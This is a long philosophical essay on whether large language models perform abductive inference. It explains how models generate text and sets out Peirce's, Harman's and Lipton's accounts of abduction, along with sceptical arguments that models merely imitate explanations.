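# Whether large language models perform abductive inference, and what a feedback loop adds

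## How a language model produces an explanation, and what is in dispute

Abductive inference, or abduction, is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it if true. A doctor does this when inferring measles from a rash and a fever. Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write explanations of this sort on request. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models infer these explanations or only write text that resembles a typical explanation.

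In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model's reply is that the battery may be weak, since cold makes batteries less efficient, or that the engine oil may have thickened, which makes the engine harder to turn over. The reply also identifies the battery as the most likely explanation, based on the user's description.

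A mechanic might give the same answer, word for word. But the user mentioned only the cold, so "based on your description" refers to very little. A mechanic who puts the battery first presumably does so because batteries often fail in the cold and thick oil seldom stops an engine by itself. The model's last sentence could have a similar basis, or the model could have produced it because people who answer such questions tend to finish by picking one cause.

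For the answer to count as inference, the ranking should at least depend on the evidence. If the user adds that the engine turns over briskly but won't start, a weak battery and thick oil should fall down the list, because both make an engine turn slowly, and something like a fuel fault should rise. The choice of the battery should also be provisional, so the model should drop it if the battery passes a load test. A single good reply can't show that either condition is met. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) point out in *AbductionBench*, a collection of tests of abduction, that a model can reach the right answer without using the relevant evidence, weighing rival explanations or revising its answer along the way. Some philosophers would require more, such as a grasp of what a battery is or some contact with actual cars, and much of the dispute is about whether those conditions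 belong in the definition.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able" (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). A typical vocabulary has between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

Mathematically, a model is a function, p_θ, that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again on the longer sequence. The program produces the answer about the car this way. By the time "battery" appears in the last sentence, the input includes everything the model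 has already written about weak batteries.

How the program picks the next token affects the quality of the text. Barolo gives the phrase "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the remainder spread over thousands of other tokens. Always taking the most probable token produces dull, repetitive text. Drawing at random from the whole distribution tends to derail sentences, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many that one is picked fairly often.

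The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, written τ. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities are in effect squared, so "participants", which began about 2.7 times as likely as "students", becomes about 7 times as likely. At τ = 2 the ratio shrinks to about 1.6. Developers can also restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) explains that deployed models depart from the single most probable choice on purpose. Some newer models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature and instead offer a control for how much reasoning text the model writes.

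Because of the random draw, the same question about the car can get a different answer on a second try. The probabilities apply to tokens, so a 70% chance that the next word is "battery" does not mean there is a 70% chance that the battery is flat. The word may be likely because the earlier words in the sentence lead to it, or because it is the word people usually use there.

### Where the probabilities come from

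Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is about 2.5 if the model gave that token 8% and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. The program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Dolma, an openly published collection of training text, has three trillion tokens, and according to Barolo about 85% of it comes from a general crawl of the web. Such text includes many passages in which people explain things to one another, such as why a car won't start. The model can pick up the vocabulary of these explanations, their causal claims and their tendency to end by favouring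 one cause, even if nobody has labelled the passages as explanations.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the question about the car, it might produce a second question, as if from the same forum. Developers change this in post-training. They first train the model on instructions paired with good responses; InstructGPT, an early example, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human writers. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. In one version, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its score serves as the reward. In another, used for mathematics and code, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is right.

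These rewards encourage different kinds of explanation. A person comparing two answers about the car sees only the text, and may well prefer the more confident one. Tone doesn't affect an automatic check on a calculation. Both kinds of training change the probabilities of the next token, so the phrase "it only predicts the next token" applies equally to a base model and to one trained for months with rewards for correct solutions. The phrase describes the output accurately but doesn't explain how the network produces the prediction, which people on both sides of the dispute tend to forget.

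### Reasoning traces and tools

Many current models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, shows the effect with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without a trace answers "sugar cube", then makes the first line fit by saying that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A system with a trace considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It rejects the pencil and the candle because they have little to do with being up high or being drowned, and settles on the coffee bean.

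As written, the second answer is a decent piece of abduction. It contains several candidates, a comparison with the clues, and a choice. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, as Barolo explains, so an immediate answer to a hard problem allows for only a little computation. Writing out the steps allows for more, and later tokens can draw on those steps.

Still, a trace consists of sampled tokens like any other text a model writes, and it may or may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. Salimi and colleagues therefore treat traces only as text and draw no conclusions from them about hidden computation. The sugar cube example is a good reason for their caution, because its line-by-line justification came after the answer.

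A model needs tools to get new facts about a particular car, because writing more reasoning text cannot supply them. Developers train models to write requests in a fixed format, naming a function and the information to pass to it. Software outside the model runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model then continues. Barolo gives the example of the weather in Vienna, which a model without tools can only make up or decline to give. For the car, the tool might be a web search for known faults or a diagnostic reader in a garage. The next token then depends partly on current information about the car that pretraining could not have supplied.

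### The model and the system around it

It therefore matters whether a claim is about a model alone or a system built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Liu uses the engineers' formula "agent = model + harness", where the harness is everything except the model: the tools, stored notes, instructions, and the program that selects what text the model receives next.

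The harness can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, compares models with and without a harness called Rethlas, in which one agent writes a proof and a second referees it, starting afresh on each submission. They repeat this until the referee finds no critical errors and no gaps. On a question about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 with Rethlas reached a correct one in 44 minutes. On a question in combinatorics, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra produced incomplete work, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Rethlas found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu chose these cases and helped to develop some of the systems in these notes, so the results show that a harness can make the difference, but not how often it does.

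Liu uses "model alone" to mean the model's web interface at its strongest setting, and such interfaces already include extended reasoning, web search and code execution. So the comparison hardly involves the bare function from tokens to probabilities, which almost nobody outside a laboratory or research group uses on its own.

Two people can disagree about whether "a language model" can test its own hypotheses and both be right, because the term can refer to different systems. It can mean a network with fixed parameters and access only to its input, or a product that writes a short program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again.

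### The main positions

Floridi and colleagues hold that models only imitate explanations, reproducing patterns of human reasoning from their training text without reasoning that way themselves. They also make the more limited claim that models generate hypotheses but cannot validate them against reality without help from other systems. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues nearly the reverse, that a model could plausibly work out what follows from a theory but cannot originate the sort of hypothesis on which Einstein built general relativity. A fourth view is that models do infer, though imperfectly, and that the open question is when. Its supporters can point to *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), which reports that several models correctly abandon a default answer when a problem's constraints rule it out.

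People can agree on one of these verdicts for different reasons. Zahavy attributes the limit to a lack of sensory and bodily grounding. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, also deny that today's models can make the leap, but they attribute this to the lack of any physical mechanism that would make the consequences of an error serious enough to force the model to give up a rule.

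Floridi and colleagues claim that models can propose hypotheses but not validate them, while Zahavy claims that models can check hypotheses but not originate them. The two claims are mostly compatible. Floridi and colleagues are talking about comparing a hypothesis with the world, and Zahavy about deriving consequences from premises, which a model can do without looking at the world. They also have different hypotheses in mind. A flat battery is a familiar explanation, whereas nobody had thought of the equivalence of gravity and acceleration before 1907. One could accept both claims and conclude that models are good at familiar guesses and at derivations, but bad at originating new hypotheses and at testing hypotheses against the world.

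*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, finds no agreed definition of abduction in the field, which makes the dispute harder to settle. Some researchers use the word for picking the best explanation from a supplied list, others for writing one from scratch. A model may do well at one and badly at the other, so conclusions about its "abductive reasoning" depend on which test the researchers ran.

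### What depends on the answer

A wrong guess costs the driver the price of a battery. In medicine the stakes are higher, and a ready explanation is just as appealing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers research published before December 2025, says that AI systems can list possible diagnoses and are more accurate than physicians in some simulated settings, but lack the reliability and consistency that clinics need. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

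A doctor with such a list has to decide how much to trust the ranking. If models only imitate, the top entry reflects what people usually write about symptoms like these. It will often be correct, because most patients have common illnesses, and for them imitation and inference give the same answer. The two give different answers when the illness is unusual, or when one odd symptom should have changed the top diagnosis. A model's good record on routine cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the cases where the doctor most needs help.

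The positions also lead to different ways of using a model. Someone who thinks that models generate explanations but cannot validate them will take the model's list, ignore its ranking and arrange tests. A physicist persuaded by Zahavy would bring her own hypothesis and use the model to work out what that hypothesis predicts. If models infer imperfectly, the ranking deserves some weight, depending on how well they have done on similar problems.

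Reading the explanation more carefully does little to make up for not knowing this. Liu warns mathematicians that an AI system writes just as fluently when it is wrong, and that its errors are hard to spot in an unfamiliar area. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a diagnosis or a suggested mechanism for a puzzling laboratory result has to be tested, and someone must first decide whether it is good enough to pay for the test.

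## Abduction: proposing, choosing and testing hypotheses

The word "abduction" comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who worked on the idea for more than fifty years and revised it several times. In a 1903 lecture, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, he gave the form that philosophers quote most often:

1. Someone notices a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
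3. So there is reason to suspect A.

Suppose a car's engine turns over slowly on a cold morning (C). If its battery were weak (A), the slow engine would be unsurprising, so the driver has some reason to suspect the battery. The driver can't conclude more than that, because thick oil would make the slow engine just as unsurprising. Treating the argument as a proof would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is to infer "A" from "if A then C" and "C".

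The same car can illustrate deduction and induction, the two other kinds of inference that Peirce recognised. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If every weak battery makes an engine turn slowly, and this car's battery is weak, then its engine turns slowly. For an example of induction, suppose a garage's records show that 45 of the last 50 cars to come in after a frost had weak batteries. This car came in after a frost, so its battery is probably weak.

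The garage's argument concludes that the battery is weak without considering how a weak battery affects an engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses this difference to distinguish induction from abduction. Induction relies only on frequencies, while abduction relies on how well a hypothesis would explain the facts, though it may use frequencies as well. New information can undermine either kind of inference, but adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends end their friendship in a terrible row and later go jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, that conclusion no longer follows, even though every earlier premise is still true.

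### Forming a hypothesis or adopting one

Peirce described abduction as forming explanatory hypotheses, and thought it was the only kind of inference that introduces a new idea. In the same year he called it "the operation of adopting an explanatory hypothesis". Forming a hypothesis is different from adopting one. For example, a mechanic who says the problem could be the battery or the oil has formed two hypotheses without adopting either.

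The three-line form describes poorly how hypotheses are formed. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second line, so anyone who follows the argument must have thought of A beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, Frankfurt then tried reading abduction as a filter that picks out which existing hypotheses are worth testing. He gave that up too, because infinitely many hypotheses would account for any given fact and the filter would exclude very few of them. The encyclopedia's answer is that accounting for a fact by entailing it falls well short of explaining it satisfactorily, which perhaps only a handful of hypotheses do.

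Peirce illustrated the surplus of hypotheses with a physicist who gets an odd result in the laboratory and could in principle suspect the positions of the planets, or a mystical word spoken by the dowager empress of China. Trillions of such hypotheses are possible, yet the physicist gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. Peirce put this down to "insight", an instinct for guessing that does far better than chance, though it is not right more often than wrong. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, explains why this is a problem for Peirce, who held that all reasoning is deliberate and self-controlled, which an instinct is not. Peirce was sure that abduction is an inference, but it can't be one if it is only instinctive guessing.

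Some scholars therefore take Peircean abduction to be the ranking of hypotheses for testing, and his rules for ranking are mostly about economy. Mohammadian illustrates them with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1964 and 1965 picked up a faint signal from parts of the sky that should have been silent. To find out whether New York City was the source, they only had to point the antenna at it. Ruling out the pigeons that had nested in the antenna took more work, because they had to be evicted, and ruling out the after-effects of a nuclear test took a long period of observation. So New York was the hypothesis to test first, although the signal turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. For Peirce, a hypothesis ranked high for this reason is easy to test, but its rank is no evidence that it is true.

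Mohammadian thinks abduction includes both the instinctive guess and the ranking by rule. Dellsén (2024) reports in *Abductive Reasoning in Science* that Peirce is more usually read as meaning the generation of hypotheses. On any of these readings, choosing what to test first is different from choosing what to believe. A driver may check the fuel gauge before the battery because looking takes almost no effort, and still think the battery is more likely to be at fault.

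### Inference to the best explanation

Gilbert Harman's 1965 paper "The Inference to the Best Explanation" is about choosing what to believe, and it gave abduction its main modern sense. Harman started from the fact that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence. Dellsén gives the example of a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. On Lavoisier's theory, burning is combination with oxygen, and a vacuum has none. On the older phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. Peirce's form gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, but they can't both be.

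Harman answered by making the inference comparative. In the textbook version, someone infers from evidence E that whichever of the candidate explanations H₁, …, Hₙ best explains E is true. Harman suggested favoring hypotheses that are simpler, more plausible and less ad hoc, and that explain more, but he openly declined to say how these considerations work.

Peter Lipton developed the idea furthest. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) separates the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely true but gives hardly any understanding. Advice to infer the likeliest explanation would be almost as empty, because the puzzle is how scientists work out which explanation is likeliest. Lipton claims that they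 use loveliness as their guide. He saw that nothing obviously guarantees the guide's accuracy, and asked why anyone should suppose "that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds". Other philosophers compare explanations by their probabilities instead.

Harman didn't discuss where the rival hypotheses come from. In Lipton's account of inference to the best explanation, as Dellsén describes it, a person first generates a limited set of rivals and then infers the best of them. Explanatory considerations matter at both stages. Because of them, the mechanic never considers the positions of the planets, and later ranks the battery above the oil.

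Harman's silence was normal in 1965, when philosophers of science usually separated the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of a theory, from the context of justification, in which people assess it. Hans Reichenbach introduced these terms in 1938, and many of his colleagues thought discovery was a matter for psychologists. Carl Hempel argued that there could be no rules for discovery, because the right guess is often very different from both the data and everything the scientist had tried before. On his view, a hypothesis is no worse for coming from a dream or from a program that predicts text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Peirce's abduction in the context of discovery and the modern kind in the context of justification, so two people who use the word may mean different stages of inquiry.

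### Weak and strong abduction

In *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Calzavarini and Cevolani call the two halves weak and strong abduction. Weak abduction finds hypotheses that deserve further inquiry, while strong abduction gives grounds for tentatively accepting one of them as the best explanation available. For example, a brain scan might show activity in the amygdala, a region that tends to be active when people are afraid. A researcher uses weak abduction if she takes this as a hint that the task frightened the participants and designs a study to find out. She uses strong abduction if she concludes from the scan that they were afraid. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning from brain activity to mental states. His criticism applies far more to the strong inference than to the weak one.

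Weak and strong abduction overlap in practice. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto's observation that reasons for pursuing a hypothesis can't always be sharply separated from reasons for believing it. A mechanic who thinks the battery is worth testing, for example, presumably considers it a fairly plausible cause. Calzavarini and Cevolani still keep the distinction because the two functions differ, and it works well enough for judging an answer. "Check the battery, the oil and the starter motor" is weak abduction, even if the order reflects plausibility, while "It's the battery, so order a new one" is strong.

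Weak abduction can be selective or creative. In selective abduction, as the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani defines it, the hypothesis comes from an existing stock, as the weak battery does. In creative abduction, the hypothesis is new. The name "selective" is unfortunate, because choosing a stock hypothesis as worth examining doesn't involve judging it the best. Newness comes in degrees. Peirce, on one scholar's reading, separated new combinations of familiar ideas from new concepts. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier combined the familiar ideas of planets and gravity when they explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by an undiscovered planet, later named Neptune. Lavoisier's oxygen was closer to a new concept. Zahavy's doubts about language models concern the creative end of this range, and a model could fail there completely while still being good at selective abduction.

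Gerhard Schurz, who regards abduction mainly as a strategy for searching among hypotheses, suggests that when someone sees footprints on a beach, the mind may quickly and unconsciously scan millions of remembered scenarios and bring only the plausible ones to awareness. In *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Kenneth Aizawa objects that nobody has produced evidence of this scan. A beachcomber who has never heard of radioactive decay can't have ruled it out as the cause of the marks, even unconsciously. Scientists, too, sometimes infer a hypothesis because it explains their result, then run a control experiment when a colleague suggests a rival. Aizawa therefore distinguishes abduction from *warranted* abduction and requires the elimination of rivals only for warrant. His objection also applies to machines, because a sensible answer is not evidence that a machine searched widely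 among rivals, even if the answer seems to require such a search.

### Generating, selecting and testing

Lipton illustrates his account with Ignaz Semmelweis's investigation of childbed fever, which involved three activities that people often conflate in the dispute about language models. Women who gave birth in Semmelweis's nineteenth-century hospital often caught the disease, and many died of it. He began with generation, proposing candidate explanations such as "epidemic influences" in the surrounding districts, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. He then turned to selection, comparing the candidates on evidence he already had. Nearly all the cases were in one of the two maternity wards, so he dropped every hypothesis whose proposed cause was the same in both. The contrast between the wards also led him to a new hypothesis. Medical students went straight from autopsies to examining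 women in the ward with most of the cases, but not in the other, so they might be carrying an infection. The last activity was testing, in which he worked out what the hypothesis predicted and checked it against evidence he had not used to form it. He had the students disinfect their hands before they entered the ward, and the fever there declined.

The evidence used to test a hypothesis can be old. Lipton thinks there is a plausible argument for giving more weight to data that a hypothesis correctly predicts than to data that its author built it to fit. An old hospital record could serve as a test if nobody had used it to shape the hypothesis.

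Peirce assigned testing to the other two kinds of inference. Deduction draws out the consequences of a hypothesis, and induction, in his sense, checks them against experience. Abduction is finished before either begins. Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, likewise describe it as the first stage of inquiry, which suggests a hypothesis for inductive testing. So a reasoner can abduce a hypothesis without testing it. Adams and Leverrier inferred that Neptune existed, and astronomers in Berlin later found the planet.

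Peirce did require that a hypothesis be testable. In another part of the 1903 lectures, *Pragmatism*, he allows a hypothesis only so far as experiment could verify it, because a hypothesis is meant to keep us from being surprised again. So somebody must be able to carry out the test, though it needn't be the person who proposed the hypothesis.

Therefore, even if Floridi and colleagues are right that models cannot validate hypotheses on their own, it remains open whether models abduce, in either the weak or the strong sense. Testing does affect what an abduction can justify. Dellsén argues that abductive reasoning supports high confidence in a theory only after a long and demanding process, while deciding which theory to investigate next requires much less.

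### Four hard cases

In Lipton's standard example of inference to the best explanation, a detective concludes that Moriarty committed the crime because his guilt would explain the evidence better than anyone else's. A detective who never visited the scene could make the same inference from photographs, a fingerprint report and witness statements. She could generate and select a hypothesis this way, but someone else would have to test it by looking for further evidence that it predicts, such as Moriarty's muddy boots.

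A doctor who has only a patient's file can still test a hypothesis. Suppose he settles on a diagnosis from the medical history, predicts from it that sodium is low, and then checks blood results he hasn't yet read. He is testing the diagnosis. If he reads the whole file first and then picks the diagnosis that fits it best, he is selecting. He may well name the same disease either way, but only in the first case did he make a prediction that could have failed. A language model usually gets the whole file at once, so it has no unread results to test a diagnosis against unless someone withholds some.

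A program that strings words together at random will eventually print "the battery is weak" next to a car with a weak battery. The sentence is true and would explain the slow engine, but the program was just as likely to print it next to a car in perfect order, so the sentence isn't an inference from anything. If a second program deletes every sentence that would not explain the slow engine, the two programs together produce explanatory hypotheses *because* they are explanatory, which is Frankfurt's filter in mechanical form. The pair would be far too slow to be practical, given Peirce's trillions of candidates, but it would perform a primitive kind of weak abduction. So the random draw in a language model's choice of tokens doesn't by itself rule out abduction. That depends on whether something else in the process ties the result to the evidence.

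The hardest case is a table of symptoms and causes. It gives measles for a rash with fever and other diseases for other symptoms, so its output does depend on the evidence. But the doctor who compiled the table did all the reasoning, and looking up a row only repeats the result. If a patient has a combination of symptoms with no row, the table gives nothing, whereas a doctor can work out which disease would account for it. Nobody could build a table that covered every combination of 100 symptoms, each present or absent, because it would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. A system of ordinary size that handles new combinations well must therefore be doing something besides retrieving whole answers.

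By Harman's standard, even a very simple program can perform a crude form of selection. It could store a list of the symptoms that each disease causes and choose the disease that explains the most of a patient's symptoms. It would diagnose poorly because it ignores how common each disease is, but it would still compare candidates by how much of the evidence they explain, even for patients its author never thought of.

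### The best of a bad lot

Inference to the best explanation can select only from the hypotheses that people have thought of. In a famous 1989 objection, Bas van Fraassen argued that if the true hypothesis isn't among them, the winner will be "the best of a bad lot", however skilled the selector is at comparing them. Dellsén gives a historical example. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of heredity, and all three theories were false. The chromosome theory, which explains heredity better than any of them, came only in the early twentieth century.

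Lipton replied that scientists who rank theories reliably must also be reliable at generating them. To rank reliably, they need background theories that are mostly true, and somebody had to generate those too. Dellsén isn't convinced, because people can rank well relative to background theories that are false. Geologists in the early twentieth century rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because accepted geophysics implied that continents couldn't move as fast as the theory required. Their ranking was correct given what they believed, and it changed when the geophysics changed in the late 1950s.

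Another reply is to add one more candidate, "none of the above" (Hₙ₊₁ = ¬H₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Hₙ), so that one of the hypotheses must be true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "none of the above" predicts nothing in particular, so it can hardly compete as an explanation. Lipton also proposed that the chosen hypothesis should be good enough in itself, as well as better than its rivals. This at least allows a scientist to infer nothing when every candidate is poor, but it wouldn't have protected the biologists, who presumably thought their theories of heredity were good enough.

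The most convincing reply is to concede part of the objection and draw only a comparative conclusion, since comparing the available hypotheses supports nothing stronger. Theo Kuipers concludes that the winner is closer to the truth than its rivals. Dellsén concludes that it is more likely to be true than they are, which is generally reason enough to adopt it as a working hypothesis. A comparative conclusion is enough for a mechanic deciding what to test next, but some decisions need more. Governments base climate policy on the theory of human-caused warming being almost certainly true or close to it, not merely better than the other theories on offer.

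Van Fraassen questions whether the conclusion deserves belief, which is no reason to deny that Darwin, Galton and Weismann made inferences. Similarly, a model that picks the best entry from a list of wrong diagnoses may have performed strong abduction. Some tests of models supply a list that includes the right answer. This removes the problem of the bad lot, but it also means that a high score is no evidence that the model can generate hypotheses.

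### What a process must do

A process performs weak abduction if it meets these conditions:

1. It starts from an observation and produces one or more hypotheses that would explain the observation if true.
2. It produces them because they would explain it. Different observations should therefore lead to suitably different hypotheses, including observations for which nobody has stored an answer.
3. Its hypotheses are testable, and plausible far more often than random guesses would be.

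The random program fails the second condition, and so does the table. The detective and the doctor meet all three.

Strong abduction can start from hypotheses that the process generated or from ones that somebody supplied, since Harman's rule applies to either. It has conditions of its own:

4. The process ranks the candidates by how well they explain the evidence, so that evidence in favour of a rival moves the rival up.
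5. It accepts the winner, in the sense that it relies on that hypothesis in what it does next, for instance by working out what else should be true or by ordering a battery.
6. The acceptance is tentative. The process accepts nothing if every candidate is poor, and it gives up the winner if later evidence favours something else.

The program that counts symptoms meets the fourth condition but fails the sixth, because it names a disease even when the best candidate covers only one of ten symptoms.

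Anyone can check most of this from the outside, by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. But Dellsén defines inference as a mental act in which someone comes to accept a conclusion *because* they take the premises to support it. A critic could grant that a language model meets all six conditions and still deny that it takes the premises to support its conclusion. Correct diagnoses won't settle that disagreement, because it is about what goes on inside the model.

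## The argument that models only generate plausible text

Correct answers don't settle whether a model infers its explanations, so sceptics usually argue from how models work. Floridi and colleagues hold that a model is stochastic at its core, meaning that it runs on probabilities, and abductive only on the surface. They limit the claim to text-only models that complete text token by token, with OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-5.1 as the main example. Their argument runs roughly like this:

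1. A model produces text by a stochastic process, drawing each token from probabilities that it learned from other text.
2. It has no grounding, meaning that nothing ties its words to perception or action, and it has no notion of truth.
3. It proposes explanations but does not validate them.
4. Its training on explanations by people, helped by the design of chat interfaces, accounts for the resemblance between its output and human reasoning.
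5. So it performs no abduction.

Parts of this argument predate Floridi and colleagues' paper. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". As Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, a parrot picks up sounds from its surroundings and recombines them, and can sound like a speaker without understanding what it says. Floridi and colleagues use the metaphor to identify two limits of these models. A model inherits the gaps and biases of its training data, and it produces text without establishing whether the text is correct.

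The first four claims don't establish the conclusion. Someone could accept all four and still think that a model abduces, though blindly and often badly. The conclusion follows only if abduction requires something that models lack, and Floridi and colleagues mostly assume that it does.

### Bob and the spilt coffee

Their clearest example is a short dialogue they created for the paper. A user writes that Alice found Bob lying unconscious in the kitchen, with a cup of coffee spilt on the floor beside him, and asks for a possible explanation. The model replies that Bob may have slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or he may have fainted, perhaps from a medical condition, and dropped the cup as he fell. It leans towards slipping, because "the spill could be both cause and result of the fall".

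Floridi and colleagues comment that the model doesn't know which hypothesis is correct and "copies the reasoning a human investigator might use". People slipping on spills is a familiar story, but if Bob is diabetic and fainted, the model's top hypothesis is wrong. A paramedic who had only Alice's sentence could make the same mistake. Abduction is fallible by definition, so a wrong guess isn't evidence that the model made no inference.

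The model's reason for its ranking is more suspicious. If Bob slipped on the coffee, it was on the floor before he fell, but if he fainted, it probably landed there as he went down. Alice's sentence leaves the order open, so it fits both explanations about equally well. The model's remark about cause and result therefore sounds like a reason for the ranking but doesn't support it. A careful investigator would either refuse to rank the two explanations or rank them by how often people slip and how often they faint.

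One invented exchange can't show how often real models do this. A follow-up question would be more informative. Suppose Alice adds that Bob is diabetic, that he skipped breakfast and that the soles of his shoes are dry. The model should now rate fainting as more likely than slipping. If she instead reports a skid mark through the coffee, it should favor slipping. A model that merely repeats a familiar story about spills would not be expected to change its answer in either case.

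### What the mechanism settles

Floridi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in which someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon and it answers "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the model has produced the most likely continuation of the words, given the text it learned from, without using any knowledge of the Moon landing.

The claim that models only generate plausible text correctly describes their mechanism, but such a description can leave out what the mechanism computes. A pocket calculator adds, even though an engineer can describe everything in it as changes of voltage, without mentioning numbers. Similarly, a physiologist can describe a brain as cells that pass ions through their membranes and fire partly by chance, without mentioning reasons. If that description were enough to rule out inference, it would mean that people don't make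 inferences either.

A sceptic can fairly reply that we got the concept of inference from people, so we already know that brains infer, and no fact about ions could change that. We don't know whether language models do. The comparison with brains therefore rebuts one argument that models don't infer, but it doesn't show that they do.

The randomness matters even less. Floridi and colleagues themselves point out that a system can be random on one description and fixed on another. Their example is Jones, who wears a suit on exactly the days his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin. Similarly, a developer can have the program always take the most probable token, so that Alice's question gets the same answer every time, but this change would not turn imitation into inference.

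Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, defends the sceptical view more precisely. He treats a model as a Markov process, whose next step depends only on its current state. The state is the most recent text, up to the model's context limit, and the model assigns each state a probability distribution over next tokens. Højer argues that when the output looks logical, it reflects statistical regularities learned from the training data. Training fits the model to the data without requiring it to obey rules of logic, so its consistency isn't guaranteed.

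He is right about the guarantee. But the Markov description fits almost any computer program, including software that checks proofs, because the next state of a machine with finite memory depends only on its present state and its input. The model also cannot simply store its regularities, just as no table could cover every combination of symptoms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, so the network has to work out its probabilities by some procedure. Højer acknowledges that the Markov description hides the structure of this process. Research on the inside of networks is needed to determine whether the procedure counts as inference.

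Højer objects only to the word "reasoning". He accepts that models perform inference, which in statistics means generalising from a sample. Floridi and colleagues make a similar concession when they write that a model infers the next word. Neither concession implies that a model infers anything about Bob, since working out which word comes next is different from working out why he is on the floor.

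*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a behavioural study of three models, argues that next-token prediction explains how the models produced their text but doesn't predict which pattern the text will follow or explain why models with different training diverge. The study describes only how models react and draws no conclusion about cognition.

### Grounding and truth

A language model has been trained on text about wet floors but, unlike a person reading about spilt coffee, has never walked on one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued since 1990 that words defined only by other words never connect with the things they stand for, which he calls the symbol grounding problem.

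Yet the evidence about Bob is itself a sentence. Anyone who answers Alice from a distance has only that sentence and cannot inspect the kitchen, like the detective who works from photographs and reports. If grounding matters here, it matters through the reader's background knowledge that spills are slippery, that people who faint drop what they are holding, and that a blow to the head can knock someone out. People have written all of this down many times, and Floridi and colleagues accept that such knowledge is often enough to mimic human causal reasoning.

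They add that it is fragile, and this objection has more force. People rarely write down physical details such as how far a cup of coffee spreads on tiles, or whether it would reach under the shoulders of a man lying beside it. Someone who has mopped up coffee has a rough idea, but a model may have nothing to go on and still answer just as smoothly. A lack of grounding should therefore produce mistakes about such details. That is a serious weakness in an investigator, but an investigator with gaps in their knowledge can still make inferences.

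Kempt and Lavie report a stronger version of the objection, made by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg. People have causal expectations about the world, so they can reject a claim as impossible however often they have heard it. On this view, a model has data but no beliefs to check the data against. Kempt and Lavie accept that models lack grounding and common sense, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. But they reply that models correct some of their own mistakes, which suggests more capacity than Felin and Holweg allow.

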